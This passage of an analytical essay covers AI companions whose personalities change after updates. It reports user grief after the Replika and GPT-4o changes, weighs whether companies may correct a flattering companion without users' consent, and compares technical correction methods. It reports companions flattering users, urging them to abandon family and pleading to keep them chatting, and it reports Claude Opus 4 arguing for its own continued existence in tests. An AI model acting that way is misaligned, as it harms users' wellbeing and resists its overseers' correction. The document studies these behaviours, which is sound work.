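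Findings about humans may not carry over exactly to AI companions. *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* warns against assuming that people rank an AI's traits in the same order as a human's. It proposes three kinds of information that users may rely on to judge whether a companion is still the same one. The first is what they recognise it by, such as its voice. The second is what it is usually like, including its humour and goals. The third is its relationship with them in particular, such as a shared joke or the role it plays in their evenings. Users may weigh these differently, so one user's companion could survive an update that ends another's.

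Users can also be distressed without seeing the companion as someone else. Butterworth called Lily Rose "a shell of her former self" and added, "what breaks my heart is that she knows it". He seems to have been closer to the users in *"Death" of a Chatbot* who saw their companion as intact but constrained. A survey that asked him only whether she was still Lily Rose might have missed his grief.

De Freitas and his colleagues also tested whether an update has to make a companion worse to hurt users. They asked 302 users of AI companions to imagine one of three updates, then rate how much the companion had become a different one and how much they would mourn.

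| Imagined update | Seems a different companion (0–100) | Mourning (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
| No change in how it thinks or acts | 18 | 14 |
| Much better at understanding language and emotion | 46 | 21 |
| Able to talk with over 8,000 other users at once, and in love with over 600 of them | 57 | 40 |

Participants agreed that both changed companions were technically more capable. Better language skills made the companion seem much less like the original but raised mourning by only 7 points, while a new ability that affected the relationship raised it by 26. Grief evidently depends more on what a change means to people than on how large it seems. The third update is an unusual improvement, though, since most people would call it infidelity in a human partner.

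None of these imagined updates made the companion more honest. A user might take honest disagreement as coldness, or as a sign that the companion had started to take them seriously, and these experiments can't show which is more common. But they do give developers a reason to test even the upgrades they expect everyone to welcome. In another of the group's experiments, people who imagined a companion turning cold expected to mourn less if they could go back to the original.

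### What users wrote after real updates

To see how people responded to the actual change, the working paper analysed 12,793 posts by 3,784 people in Replika forums on Reddit in January and February 2023. The forums received 93 posts a day before 3 February and 374 a day afterwards. Posts mentioning mental health rose from 4 to 63, or from 0.13 to 0.65 percent of the total. Posts mentioning a refund rose from 3 to 321, so anger about money was also a large part of the reaction.

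The timing makes the update the likely cause. The average daily share of negative posts was 11 percentage points higher after the removal than before it. The share fell by 1 point over the same weeks of 2022 and by 4 points after a routine Replika update in June 2023.

The mental-health figures are rougher because software searched for phrases such as "I feel alone", which people also use when they are not ill. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, they found that 34 explicitly mentioned mental-health struggles and 32 blamed these on changes to Replika. The software that sorted posts by emotion also detected more joy after the update, but much of it was irony, nostalgia and tips for getting round the filters.

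De Freitas and his colleagues published a larger analysis in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2026. Boles reports that it covers 54,861 posts from Replika and ChatGPT forums, written in the 30 days before and after each company's update. The share of negative posts rose from 13 to 38 percent in the Replika forums after the 2023 removal, and from 20 to 33 percent in the ChatGPT forums after OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025. Users of both described a companion that was "gone" or had become "someone else".

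The published Replika analysis shows almost twice as large a rise in negative posts as the earlier working paper. The daily averages in the working paper imply that about 25 percent of posts were negative before the update and 38 percent after it. The published analysis has a similar share after the update but a much lower one before it. The two cover nearly the same weeks, so the difference most likely comes from how posts were selected or classified. A developer using these results as a benchmark should treat the size of the rise as uncertain by a factor of two.

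The published paper found that about 20 percent of Replika posts expressing the loss of an attachment mentioned mental health. The working paper's figure was only 0.65 percent because it covered every post after the update, including jokes and demands for refunds. The corresponding figure for ChatGPT was 15 percent. None of these is the percentage of users who became unwell.

Several differences could explain why Replika users reacted more strongly. Replika is built for intimate relationships, while most people in a ChatGPT forum probably don't have a companion. OpenAI had also publicised GPT-5 in advance, whereas Luka gave no warning. Two cases are too few to tell how much each difference mattered.

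Do and colleagues compared more cases, analysing 7.1 million posts and comments from companion forums from 90 days before to 14 days after each of 19 disruptions. To allow for background trends, they also tracked forums about films, mental health and Amazon's voice assistant Alexa. On average, when a disruption began, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10 percent and the odds that it expressed suicidal feelings rose by 11.5 percent. If 2 percent of posts had expressed suicidal feelings beforehand, about 2.2 percent would do so afterwards. The uncertainty range for suicidal expression includes no change.

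The type of disruption made a larger difference. Some disruptions removed or severely restricted something that users relied on to keep the relationship going, such as a particular model or romantic conversation. If other disruptions left the odds of suicidal expression unchanged, these would raise them by about 46 percent (plausible range 10 to 91 percent). Loneliness, stress and depression also rose more after these disruptions, but stress and depression then tended to subside faster, which suggests that some people adjusted within two weeks.

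Automatic classifiers are also a weak point. Those that Do and colleagues used to detect suicidal feelings were about 90 percent accurate in earlier tests. If 20 of 1,000 posts are truly suicidal, a 10 percent error rate would mean about 98 false alarms and 18 correct detections. A model trained on a suicide-support forum might also flag a post saying that Luka "killed" the writer's partner, so some of the measured rise could be a change in vocabulary. The moderators who posted hotline numbers evidently thought at least some of the danger was real.

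Reddit users are also an unusual group. The 3,784 people in the working paper are fewer than 2 in every 1,000 of Replika's reported users, and De Freitas expects them to react more strongly than the average person. When a forum receives four times as many posts, some will come from newcomers who joined because they were upset, which raises the negative share even if existing members feel the same as before. On the other hand, a user in serious distress may not post at all.

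Some of these people were probably struggling before any update. *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*, from the Helsinki Institute for Information Technology, reports that Replika users' Reddit posts contained more signs of loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts than those of comparison groups. Interviewees often said they had turned to a companion when they were lonely, grieving or going through a breakup. An update can be dangerous even if it doesn't cause all of a user's distress, because it may take away what they were using to cope.

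All this evidence covers a short period. In the working paper, negativity stayed above its earlier level for nearly a month, almost as long as the data lasted. None of the forum studies tracked individuals over the next year to see who recovered, moved to another app or became seriously ill.

### What a developer can work out beforehand

Before an update, a developer can rate it on four risk factors that Do and colleagues propose: whether the change removes something that sustains the relationship, whether it affects a vulnerable group such as children, whether users will know in time, and whether they will get practical help. Across the 19 events studied, lost features and missing help were associated with larger immediate rises in distress. Poor communication was associated only with depression that worsened over the following days. The vulnerability of the group made no detectable difference,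 perhaps because few of the events involved vulnerable groups.

These ratings would probably understate the effect of correcting a personality trait. Do and colleagues rated the April 2025 GPT-4o update low for relational loss because users kept the same model and features. They also rated Character.AI's PipSqueak 2 low, despite the complaints that characters no longer matched their earlier personalities. Making a companion less flattering would also leave every feature in place, but it might change what users recognise it by.

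A developer should also test for identity discontinuity directly. It could give some willing users the corrected companion for two weeks and others the existing one, without telling them which they had. It would then ask both groups whether this was still the same companion and whether they missed anything about it. The second group provides a baseline, which is needed because even people who imagined an update that changed nothing scored 18 for discontinuity and 14 for mourning. This test also avoids asking people to predict how they would feel about a change they haven't experienced.

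The developer can usually also estimate how many users are at risk. Luka knew who paid for a romantic partner and how long each person had used the app. De Freitas and his colleagues found that users with lifetime subscriptions felt closer to their companions than monthly or annual subscribers did, and that paying users mourned more when they felt the companion had changed. Payment status is an imperfect guide, since free users also complained that their Replikas' personalities had changed, but a company can still use it to identify a high-risk group without reading anyone's intimate conversations.

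Long-term effects are much harder to forecast, partly because people find replacements that nobody planned. While looking for an explanation of Lily Rose's behaviour, Butterworth met a woman in California who was mourning her own chatbot. They began texting and role-playing together, she as a wolf and he as a bear.

Rare crises are even harder to estimate. Suppose a change would push one user in 5,000 into a suicidal crisis. A trial with 1,000 volunteers would have about an 82 percent chance of producing no such crisis, and the developer might reasonably call the change safe. But the change would cause about 50 crises if it were released to 250,000 people, the number who paid for Replika. The trials a developer is likely to run can't rule out a risk this small, so it needs to have crisis support ready before the update even if every volunteer was fine.

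## Whether a company may change a companion without its users' consent

A developer may have good reason to think a trait harmful, and know roughly how much removing it will hurt users, but still not have the right to remove it. Companies usually assume they have this right because their terms of service let them alter the product. Many users disagree. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) classified 57,419 posts from the campaign to save GPT-4o. Of the 22,879 that gave a reason for keeping the model, 29 percent cited users' rights or the legitimacy of the decision, and about a third of those gave no other reason.

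An invented case makes the arguments easier to compare. Paul is 41, lives alone and has talked to an AI companion every night for a year. After a quarrel at his father's birthday party, he tells it that he is going to block his parents and his sister for good. The companion replies, "You've carried them for long enough. You don't owe them an explanation, and you've got me." Hiniker found similar messages from real companions. Some presented themselves as the only ones who truly understood the user, and said that family or friends would not understand or did not deserve the user's confidences.

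The company wants to retrain Paul's companion so that it stays affectionate but stops endorsing drastic decisions after hearing only one side. Paul would refuse the change if asked.

Whether the companion should change, who may decide that, and how to make the change are separate questions. A change can be a good idea even if the company had no right to impose it alone. A company can also be entitled to make a change and still do it badly, as Luka did when it let Replika users find out about the new limits by having their companions refuse them.

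### The duty to stop a product from harming people

1. A company should stop its product from seriously harming people if it can do so at reasonable cost.
2. Paul's companion is encouraging him to make a decision that could seriously harm him.
3. The company can stop this by retraining the model.
4. Therefore the company should retrain it, whether or not Paul agrees.

The usual objection to changing a companion without its users' consent is that it is paternalistic, because it overrides their choices for their own good. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a man's "own good, either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him to do anything. Mill allowed a narrow exception. If a man is about to step onto an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him, a bystander may pull him back, because he doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the bridge is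 only risky, the bystander should warn him and let him cross.

Joel Feinberg built on this in *Harm to Self* (1986). Hard paternalism overrides a choice that a competent adult has made freely and with the relevant facts. Soft paternalism interferes only when a choice is substantially involuntary, perhaps because the person is misinformed or distraught, or for just long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. Feinberg accepted only soft paternalism, and wanted stronger evidence that a choice was voluntary when the possible harm was more serious or harder to reverse.

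Paul is writing at one in the morning, a few hours after the quarrel. He takes the companion's agreement as a judgement about his family, though it would have agreed with almost any plan. Soft paternalism could therefore justify having the companion suggest that he wait until the weekend. If he waits, understands how the companion works and still wants to leave his family, Feinberg's theory gives the company no reason to stop him.

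Refusing to help someone can be paternalistic, so the company can't fully defend the retraining by replying that it has only withdrawn its encouragement and that Paul can still block his family. Seana Shiffrin argued in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000) that whether a refusal is paternalistic depends largely on the motive. If the company retrains the model because it thinks Paul would be better off with his family, it is putting its judgement in place of his, but if it does so because the software has only his account and shouldn't tell him he is right on that basis, it is making a decision about its own conduct.

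The two motives would also lead to different corrections. The paternalistic motive supports training the companion to argue for reconciliation, which could be dangerous if Paul's father is violent. The other supports only removing an endorsement the companion has no basis for.

### Harm to other people

1. A company may act without a user's consent to prevent its product from harming others.
2. Paul's companion is encouraging him to abandon his parents and sister, who never agreed to any terms of service.
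3. Therefore the company may change the companion without Paul's consent.

Mill would accept the general principle, since he thought that preventing harm to others could justify compulsion. The principle is hard to apply here because adults are free to stop seeing their relatives. In *Harm to Others* (1984), Feinberg argued that a setback to someone's interests is the kind of harm that can justify interference only if it also wrongs them. Paul's mother might be miserable without him, but she has no right to his visits. The argument is much stronger if she depends on him for care, or if he is planning to threaten his father.

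But the company may wrong the family even if Paul doesn't. Suppose the companion tells him that his mother never loved him. Leuenberger points out in *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be* that a companion knows only what the user chooses to share, and cannot observe his actions or ask anyone else about them. The companion would be making a grave accusation against his mother without ever having heard from her. She could reasonably complain, and the company can address her complaint by stopping the companion's accusations while leaving Paul free to make his own.

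### Preferences that flattery has produced

1. A wish counts for less if someone else produced it for their own gain, by means that the person would reject on learning about them.
2. Some companies produce users' wish to keep a companion unchanged in this way.
3. Therefore a company can give that wish less weight when it decides whether to correct the companion.

The business model partly supports the claim about companies. In *Cruel companionship*, Muldoon and Parke (2025) describe an "engagement-wellbeing paradox", in which a developer can profit from prolonging the loneliness it promises to relieve, because dependent users bring in more revenue and data. Their analysis covers apps sold for companionship, not general-purpose models, whose developers have different financial incentives. Such apps can keep people in a conversation they had decided to end by pleading with them when they say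 goodbye, a tactic De Freitas and colleagues tested.

But every wish has causes, many of them commercial. People don't usually discount a man's love of football because a television company encouraged it. Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to separate the cases by what people think of their own desires. An unwilling addict wants the drug but also wants that desire not to govern what he does, while a willing addict is content to be moved by it.

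Paul could be like either of them. If he often wishes he didn't need the companion's approval, the correction would serve a desire he endorses on reflection. If he has thought it over and is glad to have someone who always takes his side, Frankfurt's theory gives the company no reason to discount his wish to keep the companion as it is.

A year of flattery may also have shaped what Paul thinks on reflection. Frankfurt considered the history of a desire irrelevant if the person now identifies with it. John Christman disagreed in *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991), arguing that a desire is a person's own only if they would not have resisted its development had they paid attention to how it came about. A company could test this fairly directly by showing Paul two conversations about the same quarrel, one in which the companion urges a son to leave his mother and one in which it urges the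 mother to disown her son. If Paul is dismayed, his wish to keep the companion unchanged rested partly on a mistake. If he says he already knew and isn't bothered, the wish deserves its full weight.

Users have good reason to distrust a company that makes this argument about an attachment it helped to create. The #keep4o movement complains that OpenAI "spent millions teaching us to trust this model" and then treated the trust as a psychiatric crisis. If a company manipulated Paul into wanting a trait, the case for keeping the trait is weaker, but his distress at losing it is just as real, and the company is more responsible for that distress.

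### The right to choose one's own relationships

1. A competent adult may choose his own relationships, including those that others think are bad for him.
2. Paul has chosen his relationship with the companion.
3. Therefore the company should not change the companion without his consent.

Users have made this argument about AI tools as well as AI partners. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) found that paying customers described the removal of GPT-4o as violating their right to choose what they work with. In *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 20 percent of the posts that made a demand asked for more control over which model people use and when it changes. *Ethical Tensions in Human-AI Companionship* (2024) treats the conflict over Replika as an ethical problem with no easy answer, and identifies an "Autonomy-Control Paradox" as one of three tensions in the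 service.

The right to choose a relationship does not include the right to dictate what the other party says. If Paul's closest friend got tired of agreeing with him, he couldn't forbid her to disagree. Paul also needs the company to keep running the companion, so he is asking for a service as well as freedom from interference.

Paul can answer that he objects to the company changing something so personal after he chose it, and isn't demanding a service for life. The company might point out that he accepted terms of service that allow changes, but a general agreement to updates is weak evidence that he agreed to lose what he valued most. Bhat (2025) argues in *Toward an Ethic of Synthetic Relationality* that users typically see little of how developers create, tune and moderate companions, which makes informed consent harder. Bhat wants platforms to seek consent repeatedly as a relationship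 develops.

This reply also weakens Paul's case for keeping the trait. Nobody asked him whether he wanted a companion that would back almost any plan he proposed, and his acceptance of the terms cannot count as consent to that flattery if it is too vague to count as consent to the correction.

Philosophical work on relational autonomy gives another reason for doubt. *Relational Autonomy* (2000), a collection edited by Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar, argues that people develop and exercise the ability to run their own lives through their relationships with others. Andrea Westlund's *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009) argues that governing oneself includes being ready to answer for one's commitments when others question them. Paul's companion never asks him to explain himself, and it is helping him to get rid of the people who would. It may therefore weaken the ability that makes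 his choices worth respecting. Leuenberger similarly argues that agreeable companions reinforce self-deception, but also thinks that confiding in a non-judgemental companion can help people see themselves more clearly.

A company could easily abuse the theory of relational autonomy by treating any lonely user as incapable of choosing. Paul holds down a job, pays his bills and knows that his companion is software, so he is a competent adult by any ordinary standard. It would also be perverse to tell someone with a violent father that he needs his family to be free. The theory gives the company a good reason to have the companion question Paul, but not to disregard his answers.

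### What a company owes after cultivating an attachment

1. Anyone who deliberately leads other people to rely on them takes on duties to those people.
2. Companion companies design features that produce emotional reliance, and profit from it.
3. Therefore they owe their users more than an ordinary vendor owes its customers.

Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, defends this argument with the example of a financial adviser. Over several months she gives a client attentive, personal advice, and he tells her about his fears and his family. She can't then justify dropping him by saying she never formally promised anything. If her firm wrote the scripts that won his trust, the firm has obligations too. Lange thinks a companion company is in the same position as the firm, because it designed the memory, warmth and attentive replies that lead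 users to rely on the companion.

Munn and Weijers (2021), in *Corporate responsibility for the termination of digital friends*, reached a similar conclusion after an earlier Replika change. In late 2020 Luka moved some features behind a paywall, and many users found that their companions no longer gave them virtual hugs. Luka said this was an unintended side effect. Munn and Weijers compare the responsibilities of such companies to those of manufacturers under product stewardship laws, who must deal with the environmental harm a product causes over its whole life. They would first ask companies to accept similar duties towards users voluntarily, with legislation as a possible next step.

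Lange argues that a company can have a special duty to users even if they know a companion is software and the terms of service rule out such a duty. Lange compares the company to an adviser, who can't use a disclaimer in the contract to cancel obligations her conduct has created. People who know a companion is software can still come to rely on it, and the design encourages them to. OpenAI has a stronger case against such a duty because it markets ChatGPT as a general assistant. Lange accepts that OpenAI's duty is weaker, but thinks a company still has one if it can foresee that people will use its assistant as a companion and lets them continue.

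Some writers go further and argue that a company which removes a model takes something that partly belongs to its users. Luo and Chen Ying Claude's *Deprecation as dispossession* (2026) makes this claim in its title. *The Constructive Trust* develops a version from property law. In a constructive trust, a court recognises another person's interest in property because it would be unconscionable for the holder to keep all of it. *The Constructive Trust* draws a parallel with a company that deliberately cultivates attachment, profits from it, and then destroys what the attachment depended on by changing the model without notice or remedy. Hausfeld's *Rights against erasure* similarly objects that companies such as Replika promote companions as lifelong partners while keeping the power to alter or delete them.

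Giving Paul ownership of his companion would be an awkward way to protect him. If he had a property interest in the companion exactly as it is, he would have one in its flattery too. Millions of users might have similar interests in the same model, and any of them could object to a repair that the others needed. Most campaigners for GPT-4o don't seem to want payment for lost property. In 46 percent of the posts that contained a demand, users wanted OpenAI to explain itself or otherwise take responsibility. They asked for compensation or a similar remedy in only 1 percent.

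Reliance is a better basis for the company's duties, and it makes Paul's case clearer. If a trusted adviser discovers that she has been giving bad advice, she has to stop, even if the client likes the advice. She also owes him an explanation and help with the consequences, which an ordinary seller might not owe. The company's duty to Paul likewise gives it reason to correct the flattery and to do so carefully.

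### Power that only one side holds

1. It is wrong to invite someone into what feels like a personal relationship while keeping the power to rewrite the other party from outside it.
2. Companion companies issue this invitation and keep this power.
3. Therefore they do something wrong even if every change they make is an improvement.

Lange calls this "Unilateral Relationship Revision Power". In an ordinary friendship, each person's contributions are their own, and no outsider controls how either of them behaves or can replace one of them while the friendship continues. None of this is true of an AI companion, because a company decides how it behaves, can change that overnight, and can put a different model behind the same name and chat history.

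As a result, nobody in the conversation can answer for the change. Suppose Paul's companion once promised always to be on his side. After the update he can accuse it of breaking the promise, but the decision was made by engineers who are not part of the relationship. Lange compares this with Rostand's play *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano feeds Christian the words that win Roxane's love. Even if Roxane knew about the arrangement, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and whatever she said to Christian would not be addressed to Cyrano. If the company reversed the update, it would again be using its power to change the companion.

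This argument does not show that the company should leave Paul's companion alone. Once the company knows what the companion is telling him, doing nothing is also a decision about how to treat him. For Lange, the wrong lies in designing a product that invites personal trust while the company keeps this power. Lange calls this *pro tanto* wrong, meaning that there is a weighty reason against it, which other reasons can outweigh. A company could avoid the problem by letting Paul run the companion on his own computer, beyond its control. But then the company could not repair the companion when it started telling him to abandon his family.

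Lange proposes outside limits on a company's power to change a companion. These include independent review of updates that affect established relationships, some separation between those decisions and the company's commercial interests, and an end to promises like "I'll always be here for you" unless the company is willing to keep them. In Paul's case, an outside reviewer could check that the update removes unfounded endorsements and doesn't also make the companion push him towards a more expensive subscription. Paul would still have less say than he would in a friendship, but someone outside the company would also judge its conduct.

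### Therapists, doctors, friends and recalls

Comparisons with more familiar situations can help, although none of them fits Paul's case well.

A therapist can end treatment even if a patient wants to continue, provided she prepares him and helps him find other care. This suggests that a company may sometimes act against users' wishes if it does so responsibly. But therapy normally has agreed goals and can end because it has met them. Companions usually have no such endpoint, and *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) counts the absence of a natural endpoint as a harmful trait. The therapist also leaves, whereas Paul would find a changed companion under the same name. His position is more like that of a patient whose therapist comes back with a different manner and can't tell him why.

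A doctor may taper a dangerous drug even if the patient would rather stay on the full dose. In 2019, the US Food and Drug Administration warned against stopping opioids suddenly, which had led to serious withdrawal symptoms, psychological distress and suicide. This gives developers a reason to watch for distress after correcting a companion. However, a doctor can examine each patient and adjust the dose, while a developer often changes a model for everyone at once and knows far less about withdrawal from flattery. Tapering also makes less sense for false accusations, because a lower dose of a drug can be safe but occasional false accusations are not. If the companion has no grounds for telling Paul that his mother never loved him, it should stop saying so entirely, not just say it less often.

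A friend who had always agreed with Paul could decide to be more honest without his permission. But she would have her own reasons, could explain them to him, and would risk losing the friendship. Lange points out that a company doesn't value any particular relationship and revises millions of them with one policy change. The friend could also leave. In *Captive friends*, Weijers (2025) argues that a companion's inability to leave can be bad for the user, though it doesn't rule out friendship. He proposes requiring products that can end a relationship after warning the user and trying to fix the problem.

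Parents who employ a nanny are a closer match in one respect, because they control a relationship from outside it. But a company can also rewrite a companion's temperament. Lange notes that parents can ask a nanny to be gentler at mealtimes, but if they dislike her temperament they have to hire someone else.

A carmaker doesn't ask drivers for permission before it recalls cars with faulty brakes. The comparison works well for a dangerous failure, such as a companion that stays in character when a user talks about suicide. It works less well for Paul, who values the behaviour that the company calls a fault. Nobody is fond of faulty brakes, and a repaired car still does everything its owner wanted. A recall can also leave people with more choice. In the United States, a private owner can usually ignore the recall letter and keep driving, but Paul can't decline an update made on the company's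 servers.

### Whether the companion has interests of its own

A few people think the companion's interests might count, as well as Paul's. Anthropic lists risks to its models' welfare among the possible downsides of retiring them, and calls this the most speculative item on the list. In fictional test scenarios, its model Claude Opus 4 produced arguments for its continued existence when it faced replacement, especially by a model that did not share its values. This is weak evidence that replacement would harm the model, because a system trained on human writing can produce such arguments without having any experiences. Anthropic claims only that models might have preferences or experiences that matter morally.

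It is also unclear whether the interests would belong to the model or to each instance, a single running copy of the model such as the one handling a particular chat. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude the ability to end conversations that caused it "apparent distress". An article in Lawfare objects that, if this precaution makes sense at all, it may have given individual instances of Claude the ability to kill themselves. If the interests belong to instances, Paul's companion may be a long series of short-lived subjects. If they belong to the model, he shares a single subject with all its other users.

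Munn and Weijers would consider the rights of chatbots after companies have met their responsibilities to users, which seems the right order on current evidence. The possibility that chatbots may have rights gives a company a modest reason to store an old version instead of deleting it. It gives very little reason to let a companion keep urging Paul to abandon his family, since nobody has explained how the companion would benefit.

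### Dividing the decision

The arguments for acting alone mainly concern whether to correct the trait, while the arguments against mainly concern who decides and how, so a company can accept much of both. It has good reason to stop the companion from endorsing estrangement, because software with only one side's account of a quarrel has no basis for such advice. It doesn't need its users' consent for that, just as a newspaper doesn't need its readers' consent to stop printing a horoscope that tells them to leave their spouses.

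That reason justifies few other changes. It doesn't entitle the company to make the companion colder, end a romance or reduce how often Paul talks to it. Those changes mainly affect Paul, so he should normally decide on them once he understands what the companion does and how the company gains from it. Leuenberger suggests letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. Paul could reasonably have a setting that makes it gentler or blunter, as long as the gentlest option doesn't bring back the unfounded advice.

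Some decisions fall between these. A company might sincerely believe that romantic talk worsens some users' isolation and also know that a ban would please its investors. It should then have to persuade someone who doesn't profit from the decision, such as the independent reviewer Lange proposes. In an emergency there may be no time for this. OpenAI was right to withdraw the April 2025 update quickly, and an outside review could have followed.

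The corrected companion could tell Paul, "That sounds like a horrible evening. What did your father say?" It could also ask whether anyone else who was there might talk it over with him. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* recommends that companions encourage users' relationships with other people, and Ciriello and Chen call for designs that enhance those relationships instead of replacing them. But the companion shouldn't press him to ring his mother. If he says that his father hit him, it should take that seriously and help him turn to a friend or a support service, because leaving may then be the best thing he can do.

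The company should ask Paul about his settings in its own name, outside the chat. If the companion he loves asked, "Do you want me to change?", he might feel he had to say no out of loyalty.

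## Changing one trait while keeping the rest of the personality

Paul's company wants his companion to stop endorsing drastic decisions about people it has never heard from, but to stay as affectionate as it was. The engineers can't simply delete the endorsements from the model, because the same weights also produce the affection, often in the same sentence. Boles notes that OpenAI's switch from GPT-4o to GPT-5 reportedly made ChatGPT both less sycophantic and colder.

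Developers have four main ways to change a trait, which differ in cost and in how easily a company can go back.

| Method | Cost | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the system prompt | Minutes of work, and some extra text for the model to read in every chat | Restore the old prompt |
| Changing what training rewards | A new training run and a reliable way of scoring replies | Reload a saved copy of the old weights |
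| Fine-tuning on chosen examples | Typically hundreds or thousands of good examples and a shorter training run | Reload the old weights, or detach the adapter if the training changed only a small set of added weights |
| Adjusting internal activations | No retraining, but engineers need access to the model's inner workings | Set the adjustment to zero |

Restoring the earlier version of the software may not restore the companion, because the model reads some of Paul's chat history before each reply. That history would still contain whatever the corrected version told him.

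### Rewriting the system prompt

The company could add two sentences to the instructions given to the model before every conversation, such as "When the user describes a quarrel, be kind about how it felt. Don't say who was right after hearing one account." OpenAI made this sort of prompt change overnight in April 2025 to fix the flattering GPT-4o update.

Such instructions tend to have less effect as a conversation gets longer. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) cites earlier work in which models drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. One suggested cause is that the prompt makes up a shrinking share of the text the model processes, so it has less influence on the next word. Sycophancy may add to the problem, since a longer exchange can make a model more inclined to agree with the user. Paul's situation is close to the worst case, because the software may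 load months of replies in which the companion took his side, and these could outweigh the two new sentences.

Where the instruction sits matters. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) found that AI agents kept an assigned identity robustly when the surrounding system anchored it. Without that anchor, the conversation history sometimes sustained the identity and sometimes undermined it. A conversation could also appear to recover while the model was still answering as someone else, so a smooth reply is poor evidence that the right character is back.

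Developers can also insert a reminder partway through a conversation. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested a reminder of about 78 tokens (roughly 60 words) in long coding sessions. It raised compliance by 8.1 percentage points on four tests of strict formatting, but a placebo with the same structure and no mention of a persona worked just as well. The reminder also included a statement that the model had no "relational opinions about the user", which would be unsuitable for Paul's companion. A companion company would have to write its own reminder and compare it with a placebo.

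The most likely side effect is that the model applies the new rule too broadly. For example, a companion told not to take sides may stay neutral when a user says that his father hit him.

### Changing what training rewards

In the earlier invented example, the flattering reply scored 0.70 and the honest one 0.65 when approval counted for half the score. The developer could give approval less weight, or could keep the weights and deduct 0.3 from any reply that endorses a drastic plan. The deduction would lower the flattering reply's score to 0.40, well below the honest reply's 0.65.

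That deduction works only if the grader, usually another model, can distinguish endorsement from sympathy. Suppose the model also produces a curt reply that refuses to discuss the matter and scores 0.45. If the grader mistakes the honest reply's sympathy for endorsement more than two-thirds of the time, the curt reply will score higher on average, and the company will accidentally train a colder companion.

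Anthropic uses a related method to shape its models' characters. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how researchers first write down the traits they want. The model then writes user messages that would bring out each trait, drafts several replies and ranks them by how well they fit the trait. Training then favours the highest-ranked replies. The process uses no human ratings, so it doesn't directly reward users' taste for flattery. Researchers still have to check closely how each trait changes the model's behaviour, because a description such as "supportive" could easily bring the flattery back.

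To protect the rest of the personality, developers commonly subtract a penalty for straying from the old model:

training score = reward − β × distance from the old model

The distance measures how much the probabilities of the next words have changed, and β sets how heavily that change is penalised. A large β helps preserve the jokes and pet names, but it also preserves more of the flattery, because the penalty applies to every change alike. The developer has to find a value that lets the reward remove the endorsements while the penalty still protects most of the personality users recognise.

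### Fine-tuning on chosen examples

A developer can also train the model on example replies instead of scoring its own replies. Engineers collect messages like Paul's, write a good reply to each, and adjust the model's weights to make those replies more likely. Lambert reports that fine-tuning on examples of a personality is more robust than prompting for it.

One demonstration suggests that fine-tuning a model into a character can change its tone without changing its decisions. Researchers fine-tuned a small Llama model into several characters and asked each where to buy steroids. All of them refused, but the sarcastic one joked about the user becoming the next Arnold Schwarzenegger, while the caring one gently suggested something healthier. Paul's company wants the reverse, which is to change the model's decision and keep its voice.

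The training examples should change as little as possible in the companion's replies. Suppose the old companion wrote, "Oh Paul, what a rotten night. You don't owe them an explanation." The new example could read, "Oh Paul, what a rotten night. What did your father actually say?" The model already assigns the opening sentence a high probability, so training on it changes little, and most of the adjustment comes from the question that replaces the verdict. The set also needs cases in which the user is right or in danger and the companion supports him firmly, or the model may learn never to support anyone.

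The same technique could preserve traits when a company has to replace the whole model. *Heirloom* (2026) does this for personalised models on phones. Before an upgrade, the phone stores the old model's answers to a set of prompts, and a new adapter on the new model then learns to reproduce them. A companion company could use the old companion's replies about football, films and bad days at work as the targets, after correcting any that endorsed something unfounded. The new model would still learn any flattery that the engineers missed.

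### Why warmth and flattery change together

Training can change behaviour that the training examples were written to leave unchanged. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) rewrote 3,667 replies from real conversations to sound warmer while keeping the content the same. They fine-tuned five models, from a small Llama to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies, and tested the original and fine-tuned versions on questions with checkable answers.

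The warmer models made more mistakes than the originals. Errors rose by 7.4 percentage points on average, and by 8.6 points on medical questions. The paper's abstract gives a larger range of 10 to 30 points, but the averages are a better guide to the typical effect. The gap was wider in two situations that are common with companions. It was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they sounded sad, compared with 6.8 points on plain questions.

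Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether any fine-tuning would have done the same damage. They trained two of the models on cold versions of the same replies, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Asking for warmth in a system prompt caused the same problem, but less strongly and less consistently. Warmth therefore seems to be the cause. The warm models also did about as well as the originals on general tests of knowledge and mathematics, apart from one drop in the smallest model, and refused harmful requests about as often. A company that ran only those tests would have seen little reason not to release the models.

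Cheng and colleagues, by contrast, found that tone made no significant difference. The results are compatible because Cheng's team set tone and endorsement separately, whereas Ibrahim's models wrote their own replies, and training them to sound warm changed what they said. A warm, honest reply doesn't particularly harm the reader, but a developer can't assume that the replies of a model trained to be warm will stay honest.

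Paul's company wants to remove agreement and keep warmth, which Ibrahim and colleagues didn't test. They also didn't choose training replies to teach warm disagreement. They did find that making a model colder didn't consistently improve its accuracy, which is a reason not to simply make the companion colder. People often soften the truth to be kind, and a model trained on human writing may have learned to do the same. Training on many affectionate replies that contradict the user might weaken the link between warmth and agreement, but the steroid refusals and Cheng's experiment show only that a particular reply can be warm without agreeing with the user. Whether a corrected model can keep this up across thousands of conversations remains to be tested.

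### Persona vectors

Fine-tuning changes a trait by training the model on examples, and the developer finds out afterwards what else has changed. Persona vectors, which Chen and colleagues introduced in a 2025 paper with Anthropic, let developers measure and adjust a trait inside the model.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, in which some directions correspond roughly to traits. To find the direction for sycophancy, they proceed as follows:

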